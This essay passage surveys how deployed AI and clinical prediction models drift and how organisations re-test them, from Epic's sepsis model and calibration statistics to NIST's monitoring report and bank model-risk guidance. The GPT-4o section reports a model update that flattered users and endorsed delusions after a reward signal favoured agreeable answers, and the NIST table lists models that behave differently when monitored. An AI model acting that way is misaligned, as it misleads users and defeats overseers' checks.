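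Even with a good AUC, hospitals also had to work out which score should trigger an alert and how often those alerts would be correct. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to send alerts at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at a score of 37. At those settings, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. The test also excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count, and Epic advises against using scores from that period.

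Many prediction models lose accuracy at new sites, as the sepsis model did. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an outside test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC fell from 0.76 on the developers' data to 0.64. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank. The paper also describes a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC was only 0.52 when researchers compared patients who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain, scanner used and priority of the X-ray order. The model had apparently learned a good deal about which scanner the hospital used for which patients, which is no help in a hospital that assigns its scanners differently.

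A date would have told Epic's customers that the data were a few years old, but it was probably more important for them to know which hospitals the patients came from, how Epic defined sepsis, and whether it counted predictions made after treatment had begun. Wong and colleagues also lacked an ideal source for Epic's figures on version 2, and cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two of the company's employees in February 2025. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1.

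### Models that rank patients correctly but overstate their risk

Researchers can isolate the effect of time by testing a model in the same hospitals year after year. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes such a test on patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers used admissions from 2003 to build seven models that predict whether a patient will develop a kidney injury in hospital. Some were simple regressions, and others were machine learning models such as neural networks. They then tested each model on admissions from the next nine years.

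All seven models continued to rank patients about as well as before, with AUCs around 0.75, but their calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often injuries occur, got worse. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% develop an injury. The models increasingly predicted more injuries than occurred.

AUC can't detect that a model's risk estimates are too high if they still rank patients in the right order. If a model gives two patients risks of 20% and 10% when the true risks are 10% and 5%, the order is right and the AUC is unaffected. But a doctor who orders extra tests for everyone above 8% would test both patients instead of one.

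The main reason was that kidney injuries became rarer. Van Calster and colleagues report that the rate fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%. A model whose predictions still averaged 7.7% would predict 77 injuries per 1,000 admissions when only 62 occurred, almost a quarter too many. This calculation is simplified, because patients also became older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. The error grew over the years for the regressions, but stayed small for the neural network and the random forest, which combines many decision trees. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a dissertation from the same year, Davis (2017) found a similar loss of calibration in models that predict death within 30 days of admission.

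Davis and colleagues built these models for research, so no doctor acted on the predictions. In a working hospital, doctors may prevent an injury because a model warned them about the patient, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. A rise in false alarms after release therefore does not always mean that a model has got worse.

EuroSCORE estimates the risk that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over the period, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Surgeons had perhaps become willing to operate on sicker patients as anaesthesia and aftercare improved, which would explain why predictions rose while deaths fell. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 without steadily declining, so monitoring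 it alone would not have revealed the growing error.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months while they were in use at a large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended use. The table gives the AUC and calibration slope for each system. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low.

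| What the system predicts or supports | AUC: before release → first six months → later | Calibration slope: same periods |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

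In the first two systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, although the AUC had hardly changed. The decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients. For example, the systems increasingly made predictions without recent vital signs or laboratory results.

This evidence is useful because the systems were in real use, but it comes from one organisation and one author, who doesn't name the systems. Some of the early drop may also have come from switching from historical records to live data, in which case the original result never quite reflected how the systems would perform in daily use.

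In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues found little decay in models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury. They trained the models at two German hospitals and tested them on later years, up to 2021, with data covering more than 370,000 cases. AUC did not differ significantly between years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one hospital, the kidney model scored 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the researchers estimated that the shift was too small to make the models less useful for clinical decisions.

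Most of these researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, which makes such software, and they tested the models on past records. They took their sepsis and delirium labels from discharge codes, which don't record when an illness began. An alert therefore counted as correct even if doctors had already noticed the illness, as it could in Epic's original test. Still, the results are good evidence that decay isn't inevitable. The paper also mentions a hospital elsewhere that shut down its sepsis model because the model's alerts more than doubled during the pandemic.

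Recording the date of a test helps with failures of this kind. A surgeon in 2011 who saw that a test of EuroSCORE dated from 2001 would have had good reason to distrust it, but could not have known from the date whether the predictions were now too high or too low. A record that also gave the death rate at the time of the test would have been much better, because a hospital knows its own death rate and could have compared the two without running the model again.

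### What the 91% in the study of model ageing counts

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, report much more decay than the study of the two German hospitals did. They observed "temporal model degradation" in 91% of 128 cases. Each case paired a model type with a dataset in a simulated deployment, so the figure is not the share of AI systems in use that get worse.

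The researchers combined four common types of model with 32 datasets. They ran 20,000 simulations, in each of which they picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year of data, and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time. They then calculated how much the error had grown:

relative error = mean squared error at the later time ÷ mean squared error at the time of training

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predictions and actual values. A relative error of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and 2 means its mean squared error has doubled.

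The paper does not state how far the relative error had to rise for a pair to count as degraded. It describes some models whose error rose slowly, some that failed suddenly after a long good period, and some whose typical error stayed low but became more variable. It later counts a model as accurate while its relative error is below 2, but it applies this limit to two sample datasets and doesn't use it to define the 91%. The 91% may therefore include both complete failures and small losses that no user would care about.

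The percentage could also easily have been different with another mix of datasets. Fifteen of those used are about flight delays at US airports, eleven about share prices, four about waiting times at outpatient clinics and two about the weather in Basel. Share prices are an unusually hard test for an ageing model. A random forest, one of the four model types, can't predict a price above the highest one in its training data, so its errors grow if a share keeps rising past that price. But the researchers deliberately excluded datasets with abrupt changes, so the 91% doesn't cover shocks like the pandemic, which would probably make performance worse.

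Some models stayed accurate for several years. In one example, a neural network began to fail after about a year, while a simple linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. Some models are much more sensitive than others to small changes in the data. Vela and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the cause lies in the models and not in the data, since the error of an unchanged model can grow only if the new data differ from the old in some way. Readers therefore need to know the type of model, as well as the test date, to estimate how long a test result will remain valid.

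### ChatGPT's answers between March and June 2023

The hospital models mostly stayed the same while their surroundings changed. The developer of an online language model can replace the model itself without users knowing. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks, including mathematics, opinion surveys, medical exam questions, visual puzzles and writing code.

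The largest change was in telling prime numbers from composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. Chen and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's decline to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, found no evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable, although many people had taken these results as proof that it was getting worse. They objected that the original test used only prime numbers. A model that always answers "prime" gets a perfect score on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" gets zero, although neither can do the mathematics. A change in the model's default guess would therefore look like a collapse in ability. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by Normal Tech,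 they distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They agreed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, so that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results.

The objection is valid for the original test, but it doesn't fully explain the later figures, which come from a mixture of primes and composites. If half the numbers are prime, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The June version's 51% is therefore about what guessing would produce, while the March version's 84% is well above it. The June version had lost a useful behavior, even if another prompt could have restored it.

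The coding test had a similar weakness. The newsletter article *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* points out that Chen and colleagues checked whether the code ran, but not whether it did what it was supposed to do. A model that began to add an explanation above correct code could fail this test. Zou, a co-author, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

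Comparing two versions also can't show when a change happened or whether scores rose and fell in between. *ChatLog* (2023) therefore tested ChatGPT on the same questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals.

The dispute about capability mattered little to a company that had built software on GPT-4, because its product broke if a prompt that worked in March failed in June. A record with a date and model version would have shown the company that the March figure came from an older model, and including the exact prompts would have let it repeat the test.

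### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans.

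OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the company's mistake in releasing a sycophantic model update. Before release, the update had done well on standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI had also given it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were good.

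None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section on the subject. Users' approval was a poor substitute for a sycophancy test, because people tend to like being agreed with.

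During training, OpenAI rewards a model for responses that score well on several signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which can favour agreeable answers. In an early explanation, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

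OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data showed that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI noticed the problem within days through monitoring and could go back to an older model. A dated record of test results would have helped users much less. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all under the same name, and it didn't announce this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Someone with a dated test result for GPT-4o could have known that the result was out of date only by finding out when the model had last changed. Even then, there was no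 sycophancy score from before the update to compare with a new one.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, but it did not commit to publishing the new sycophancy scores.

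## Why measuring again after deployment is hard

Researchers in Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because the hospital's records already showed which patients had developed sepsis. Many organisations that want to repeat a test don't have these correct answers, called labels, and some lack them because they use the system. Most of the difficulties concern labels, so they affect careful developers as much as careless ones.

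### Late, expensive and missing labels

A classifier reads an X-ray for tuberculosis in seconds, but the laboratory culture used to check its answer can take weeks. If a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, nobody can score the prediction until the 30 days are over. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual substitutes for delayed labels, such as billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days. These surrogate labels come sooner, but they contain errors and, like models, can become less accurate over time.

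Labeling is also the expensive part of a test. *FLARE* (2026), a framework for hospitals deciding whether to adopt an AI system, includes a cost estimate for a set of 344 cases from Heidelberg. Labeling one case takes a radiologist about 22 minutes and costs 16 Canadian dollars, while running the model on it costs 27 cents.

In some cases, the label needed to check a system's output never exists. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and an open question put to a chatbot may have no agreed correct answer.

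### How many cases a new test needs

Suppose the recorded sensitivity of the tuberculosis classifier is 90%, and the clinic wants to know whether it has fallen to 85%. By the usual conventions, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if nothing has changed (counting apparent rises as well as falls), and it should detect a real fall to 85% at least 80% of the time. With s₀ for the recorded sensitivity and s₁ for the lower one, the number of ill patients needed is approximately:

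n = [1.96 × √(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.84 × √(s₁(1 − s₁))]² ÷ (s₀ − s₁)²

For 90% and 85%, this gives 316 ill patients. Healthy patients don't count because they provide no information about sensitivity. If 2% of people are ill, as in the screening van, the clinic has to draw about 15,800 people at random and label every one to find those 316. At the Heidelberg rate, that would take a radiologist about 5,800 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

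| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Ill patients needed | People to label if 10% are ill | People to label if 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,856 | 18,560 | 92,800 |
| 85% | 316 | 3,160 | 15,800 |
| 80% | 86 | 860 | 4,300 |
| 70% | 24 | 240 | 1,200 |

Large failures are much easier to find than small ones. A small clinic can check that its classifier's performance hasn't collapsed, but it can't easily confirm that performance still matches the recorded figure.

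Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula treats the recorded 90% as exact, although in the example it came from only 100 ill patients. With a baseline that uncertain, comparing the two results would detect the fall to 85% only about 40% of the time, no matter how many new patients the clinic tested. If both tests were the same size, each would need 686 ill patients. The size of the developer's test before release therefore partly determines whether anyone can check the result later.

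Dolin and colleagues propose that organisations decide in advance how large a drop they would tolerate, and then test whether the actual drop is larger. This sensibly avoids withdrawing a useful classifier over half a percentage point, but it requires more data. If the clinic tolerates a drop of two points, it has to distinguish 85% from 88% instead of from 90%, and the number of ill patients needed rises from 316 to nearly 1,000. Repeating the test also makes false alarms more likely. A clinic that tests every month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Statisticians can correct for this with stricter limits, but real drops then take longer to detect.

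### Clinics often check only the cases the system flags

The clinic sends only flagged patients for laboratory tests, so after a month it has test results for every patient the classifier flagged and none for the patients it cleared. The clinic can calculate what share of the flags were right, but not the classifier's sensitivity, which would appear to be 100% because every ill patient the clinic knows about was flagged.

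Statisticians call this verification bias, and they described it decades ago for medical tests whose result determines who gets a biopsy. It gets worse when software works alone. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article about the United Kingdom, points out that hospitals can no longer compare the software's reading with a radiologist's if no radiologist looks at the image. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal.

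Having a radiologist reread cleared X-rays would work, but slowly. In the van, two of every 884 people the classifier clears have tuberculosis, so a radiologist who rereads 1,000 cleared X-rays can expect to find two or three cases. If sensitivity dropped to 70%, the classifier would miss three times as many patients, but the radiologist would still find only about seven cases, and chance could easily obscure the difference.

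Some makers investigate each missed diagnosis they learn about. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023) describes an AI system called DERM that had classified more than 60,000 skin lesions for Britain's National Health Service, in care pathways that identified 5,385 confirmed cancers. When someone discovered a cancer that DERM had missed, three dermatologists and an AI expert reviewed the images and the tissue report to find out why. Such reviews help makers fix a system, but they don't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many misses remain undiscovered.

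### Successful treatment can make a good model look bad

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses TREWS, a system that estimates the risk that a patient will go into septic shock under standard care. Its alerts led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and more often. If a treated patient doesn't go into shock, the hospital can't tell whether the antibiotics prevented it or the alert was false.

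Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would go into shock without extra treatment. The model flags 90 of them, along with 90 patients who would have been fine. Doctors treat all 180, and the treatment prevents shock in 60 of the 90 who would have had it. The hospital's records now show 40 cases of shock, 30 in flagged patients and 10 in patients the model missed. The model's sensitivity appears to be 30 out of 40, or 75%, when it is really 90%. Only 17% of its alerts appear correct, when the true figure is 50%. If the treatment worked for every flagged patient, both figures would appear to be zero.

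In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how a model's alerts can distort later measurements of its performance by prompting treatment. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model hadn't changed. They warn that a hospital might retrain or abandon a model that seems to be failing because its alerts led to effective treatment.

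Bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmission. Emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient the model has marked as high-risk, and the readmission then counts as a correct prediction.

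### Experts disagree, and definitions change

When few people are ill, even a small error rate in human labels can make a classifier's measured sensitivity much too low. Suppose an expert in the screening van recognises all 20 ill people in every 1,000 but wrongly calls 10 of the 980 healthy people ill, and so is right 99% of the time. The classifier flags 18 of the ill people and, at its usual false positive rate, one of the 10 mislabelled people. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 19 out of 30, or 63%. At the chest clinic, where 10% of patients are ill, an equally careful expert's labels would give 83%. An organisation comparing the two results would see sensitivity fall by 20 points, although the classifier catches 90% of ill people in both places.

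Experts disagree about how to define sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. They hid the scores from clinicians so the predictions couldn't affect the outcomes, and evaluated the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis.

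| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The highest and lowest AUCs differ by 0.09, which is more than any of the four systems in Kopanitsa's study lost in up to two years of use. A hospital that changed its definition between two tests could therefore mistake the change for severe drift, or miss real drift. Using the same named definition in both tests may not be enough, since Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) found in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* that small differences in how researchers apply Sepsis-3 also affect measured performance.

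Medical bodies change definitions for good reasons, but without regard to the models that depend on them. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) describes the 2016 move from Sepsis-2, which was based on signs of inflammation, to Sepsis-3, which requires organ dysfunction. A hospital can then keep the old definition so that new results are comparable with earlier ones, or adopt the new definition so that results stay relevant. It is probably best to score the same predictions against both definitions, as Dutta and colleagues did.

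The study also shows that the number of labels isn't always the obstacle. The researchers labelled nearly 200,000 encounters with database queries and checked 35 patient records by hand. When a computer can derive the label from existing records, labelling 15,800 cases takes little work, and the main concern is how the label is defined.

### Checking for change without new labels

The easiest remedy is to compare the system's current inputs with those from the original test. Standard statistical tests can show, without labels, whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. But to treat the result as a sign of how well the system works, an organisation must assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed. Dolin and colleagues note that organisations usually can't verify this assumption.

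*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) gives the example of a web shop whose model predicts which customers will leave, using their age and recent page visits. First the shop advertises to young people, and the average age of its customers falls. Then a competitor's campaign draws young customers away. Both events change the inputs, but only the second makes the model's learned rule wrong. A test that only checks whether the inputs have changed would raise an alarm both times. That test would miss a change in a health ministry's definition of tuberculosis, because the X-rays given to a diagnostic model would look the same as before.

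Other methods estimate the new accuracy itself. One such method in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) is importance weighting, which gives more weight to old test cases that resemble the current ones. Suppose half of the ill patients in the original test were X-rayed on an old machine, where the classifier caught 85% of cases, and half on a new one, where it caught 95%. If 80% of ill patients are now X-rayed on the old machine, the estimated sensitivity is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 95%, or 87%. This estimate is correct only if the classifier's sensitivity on each machine hasn't changed.

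Another method estimates accuracy from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own answers, but it works only while the model is well calibrated. Calibration deteriorated first in two of Kopanitsa's four systems, so the estimate may fail just when the hospital needs it.

Each of the many variants makes its own assumption. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) assumes that change is gradual, so it couldn't handle a new X-ray machine. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) could, because it assumes that the inputs change while the correct answers stay the same, but it couldn't handle a new lung infection that looks like tuberculosis. Every method needs such an assumption, because two groups of patients can have identical X-rays but different diseases, and a calculation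 that uses only the X-rays must give the same answer for both.

### Labelling fewer cases

An organisation that can label only some cases can choose which ones. Dolin and colleagues recommend labelling those about which the model is most uncertain, since errors tend to be concentrated there. A sample chosen this way contains too many hard cases, so its error rate is higher than the model's overall rate. *Active Testing* (2021) corrects for this by weighting. If the clinic rereads every borderline X-ray but only one in twenty of the others, each error found among the others counts as twenty. The correction works on average, but a single unexpected error in the thinly sampled group can change the result a lot.

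The clinic can also stop testing early. *Advanced Tutorial* (2025) describes a test that collects labels one at a time and ends once the evidence is strong enough, without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. Detecting an obvious failure therefore takes few labels. Such tests are useful as triggers, but they show only whether two sets of data differ. A reader of a model card needs the new sensitivity, and to measure that the clinic must still collect data from enough ill patients.

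Both approaches depend on the clinic being able to get a correct label for any case it chooses. They save work when labels are expensive, but when treatment prevents an outcome, they can't show that it would have occurred.

### Withholding alerts, or estimating what treatment prevented

A hospital could observe those outcomes by hiding the model's alerts for a random group of patients, who would receive ordinary care. The random choice makes the group representative, so the hospital can measure sensitivity without guessing which outcomes treatment prevented. Ansari and colleagues object on ethical grounds, arguing that once doctors rely on a model, patients without its alerts may be at risk.

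This objection is very strong because the hidden group has to be large. If 2% of patients go into shock, the hospital needs 15,800 patients in that group to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. About 270 of them would go into shock after the hospital suppressed a correct alert. This might be tolerable for a model with a modest effect on treatment, but few ethics committees would accept it for one that saves lives.

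The hospital could instead monitor only patients who received standard care. These are mostly people with low predicted risks, so an overall error rate would be misleading. Feng and colleagues showed in 2022 that the hospital can still detect change if it compares patients who had similar predicted risks. The comparison is valid if, among patients with similar predictions and recorded characteristics, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have become ill. It is also valid if the two are related but the resulting bias stays constant over time. The method works less well as doctors come to trust the model, because they then leave few high-risk patients untreated.

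Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented cases back. In the septic shock example, treatment prevented 60 cases:

- Positive predictive value = (30 + 60) ÷ 180 = 50%
- Sensitivity = 1 − 10 ÷ (40 + 60) = 90%

Both results are correct, but only because the example gives the number 60. A real hospital would have to estimate that number from the effect of the treatment. If its estimate were 30, it would calculate a predictive value of 33% and a sensitivity of 86%. The estimate is accurate only if the hospital has accounted for everything that affects both who gets treatment and who becomes ill, and no test can confirm that it has. Ansari and colleagues have so far shown that the method works in simulations.

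### Language models as graders

Many developers of chatbots and other systems that produce text have a second language model grade the answers. This is fast and cheap, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic errors in the grades. For example, a grade can depend on how the developer words the instructions or on the order in which the answers appear. Most developers either treat the grades as correct or apply rough fixes.

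*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a small sample, measuring the grader's error rates on it, and correcting the overall result:

true share of good answers = (share the grader accepts − share of bad answers it accepts) ÷ (share of good answers it accepts − share of bad answers it accepts)

If a grader accepts 80% of all answers, and the human-labeled sample shows that it accepts 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, the true share of good answers is (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30), or 77%. This assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on new answers as on the sample. If a later chatbot writes more persuasively and the grader starts to accept 40% of its bad answers, an 80% acceptance rate means that only 73% of answers are good. The developer would need a new human-labeled sample to notice the change. Even that sample is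 an imperfect standard, because human annotators often disagree about which answer is better (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025).

Language models can also produce labels for other kinds of AI. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a project in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and compares them with the output of an imaging system. Hospital staff then inspect the cases where the two differ. This could make it practical to collect thousands of labels. But the comparison is informative only if the radiologists reach their conclusions independently. If they have seen the imaging system's answer and tend to accept it, the labels will contain the same mistakes.

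### NIST's list of difficulties

In March 2026, NIST published a survey of these and other problems, the monitoring report AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside specialists and one with 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report elsewhere gives a total of more than 250. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted their findings into six categories of monitoring.

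| Category | What organisations monitor | One difficulty on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Lack of good correct answers to test against |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system | Little knowledge of who the users are |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Models that behave differently when monitored |
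| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | No settled measures of benefit |

Reassessment mostly belongs to the first category. Participants wanted deviation thresholds and asked whether anyone had established a baseline before release. They also complained that reliable correct answers are scarce, and Rao and colleagues cite Dolin and colleagues on this point. The Dolin paper covers only predictive models in healthcare and explicitly excludes language models, whereas AI 800-4 is mainly about generative AI. The most developed statistical methods are therefore for systems other than those NIST is most concerned with.

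Participants had not settled how often to measure either. They asked whether to measure at set intervals or in response to events, whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous, and who should do it. Another question in the literature is when an organisation may stop measuring. One participant asked how to keep technical and policy documents "synched" as systems change. Rao and colleagues list this question under the rapid pace of change but do not answer it.

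The survey is good evidence that practitioners regard these problems as unsolved, but not of how common or serious each one is. Rao and colleagues counted how often a topic came up among people NIST had invited and in papers the researchers had selected. They did not prescribe a method, a minimum sample size or an interval between tests. In the accompanying announcement, *New Report*, NIST describes identifying and organising challenges as the main contribution, and asks readers how it could best support people who monitor AI systems.

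## Management frameworks, from bank guidance in 2011 to NIST and ISO in 2023

US banks have had official guidance on retesting their models since April 2011, seven years before the first model card. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7, is an early example of a management framework. Such a framework sets out how an organisation should run its checks, including who does them, when, and what happens after a bad result, whereas a datasheet or model card describes one dataset or model.

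### What the 2011 guidance expected of banks

The OCC's version (2011) defines validation as verifying that models perform as expected, "in line with their design objectives and business uses". NIST would later call the check against design objectives verification, and keep the word validation for the check against business uses. Under the OCC's guidance, banks should validate every part of a model, from input data to output reports, whether they buy the model or build it.

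People who neither developed the model nor use it should generally validate it, and they should have no stake in the outcome. Developers may run some of the tests, because they are sometimes best placed to, but someone independent should then review the results critically and do further checks. The agencies suggested that banks tie pay to the quality of validation, and they wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers. They were wary of users' opinions, since users may believe that a model carries little risk simply because decisions based on it have gone well for the bank.

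This is much stricter than the 2018 proposals, which leave the testing to whoever made the dataset, model or service. But the independent reviewer can be a colleague from another department.

Validation begins before first use. If it reveals serious problems, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight limits, until they are fixed. A bank that lacks the data for a proper test should record that fact and tell the model's users and senior managers.

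The checks continue for as long as the model is in use. In good economic times, estimates of risk can become too optimistic, and it may be hard to tell from recent data how the model would perform in a recession. The agencies also give the example of a bank that changes its rules for granting loans while its credit model stays the same. Bad decisions can then cost the bank money before anyone notices the model has got worse.

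The guidance divides validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. For the first, validators examine the theory, assumptions, variables and data behind a model. They check that the data resemble the bank's own customers or markets, which is especially important when the data came from elsewhere or the bank is selling something new. They also make small changes to the inputs to see whether the output changes sharply. These checks require no new labels and can find faults that don't show up in a test score. For example, a validator reviewing the inputs of the first Epic sepsis model would have had good reason to question the use of antibiotics to predict sepsis.

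For ongoing monitoring, the agencies wanted banks to regularly repeat many of the tests from a model's development as new data arrived. This amounts to reassessment, as long as someone compares the new results with the old ones.

Monitoring also includes process verification, which means checking that data feeds are accurate and complete, that only approved people can change the code, and that a log records every change. These checks would probably have caught the missing vital signs and laboratory results in Kopanitsa's study early, without waiting for labels.

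Monitoring also includes benchmarking, which in this guidance means comparing a model with other models or data. (In AI research, a benchmark is usually a public test.) A bank can compare its credit model with a vendor's, or check a fast pricing model against a more accurate one that is too slow to run every day. The bank should investigate disagreements, but a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. Agreement is some evidence in the model's favour, though the agencies warn that it can give false comfort. For example, two credit models that both learned from ten years of good economic conditions may well agree with each other until a recession starts.

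Banks should also analyse overrides, cases where staff ignore or reverse the model's output. Suppose loan officers approve 100 applicants whom the model would have rejected, each with an estimated 12% risk of defaulting within a year. The bank would expect 12 defaults. If only three occur, the officers probably have information that the model doesn't use, since chance alone would produce three or fewer defaults only about one time in 700.

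These 100 override loans also give the bank some repayment data it normally lacks, on people its model would refuse. The sample makes that group look more creditworthy than it is, though, because the officers presumably picked the most promising applicants.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what later happened. In back-testing, one form of outcomes analysis, the bank makes this comparison over a period not used to develop the model. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% risk of defaulting within 12 months. The bank would then compare the 200 defaults it expected with the number it counted a year later, such as 260.

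Banks generally compare such a count with an expected range around the forecast. With n for the number of borrowers and p for the risk of each, and if borrowers default independently of one another, the count should fall within this range about 95% of the time:

np ± 1.96 × √(np(1 − p))

For this bank the range is 173 to 227. A count of 260 is well outside it, so the bank should find out whether the model omits something important or has the wrong mathematical form, or whether the result was just bad luck.

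But borrowers don't default independently, because a recession or a factory closure affects many of them at once. If ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults, the range becomes:

np ± 1.96 × √(np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Even a correlation of 0.001 widens the range to between 109 and 291, so 260 defaults no longer look unusual. Because the guidance lets each bank choose its technique, two banks with the same model and the same 260 defaults could reach opposite but defensible conclusions.

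Some banks allow for a model's errors by making its output deliberately pessimistic or by holding extra capital. The agencies consider this prudent up to a point but warn that cautious assumptions may not stay cautious. If the bank in the example had added a 20% safety margin to its forecast, it would have planned for 240 defaults, which was still too few.

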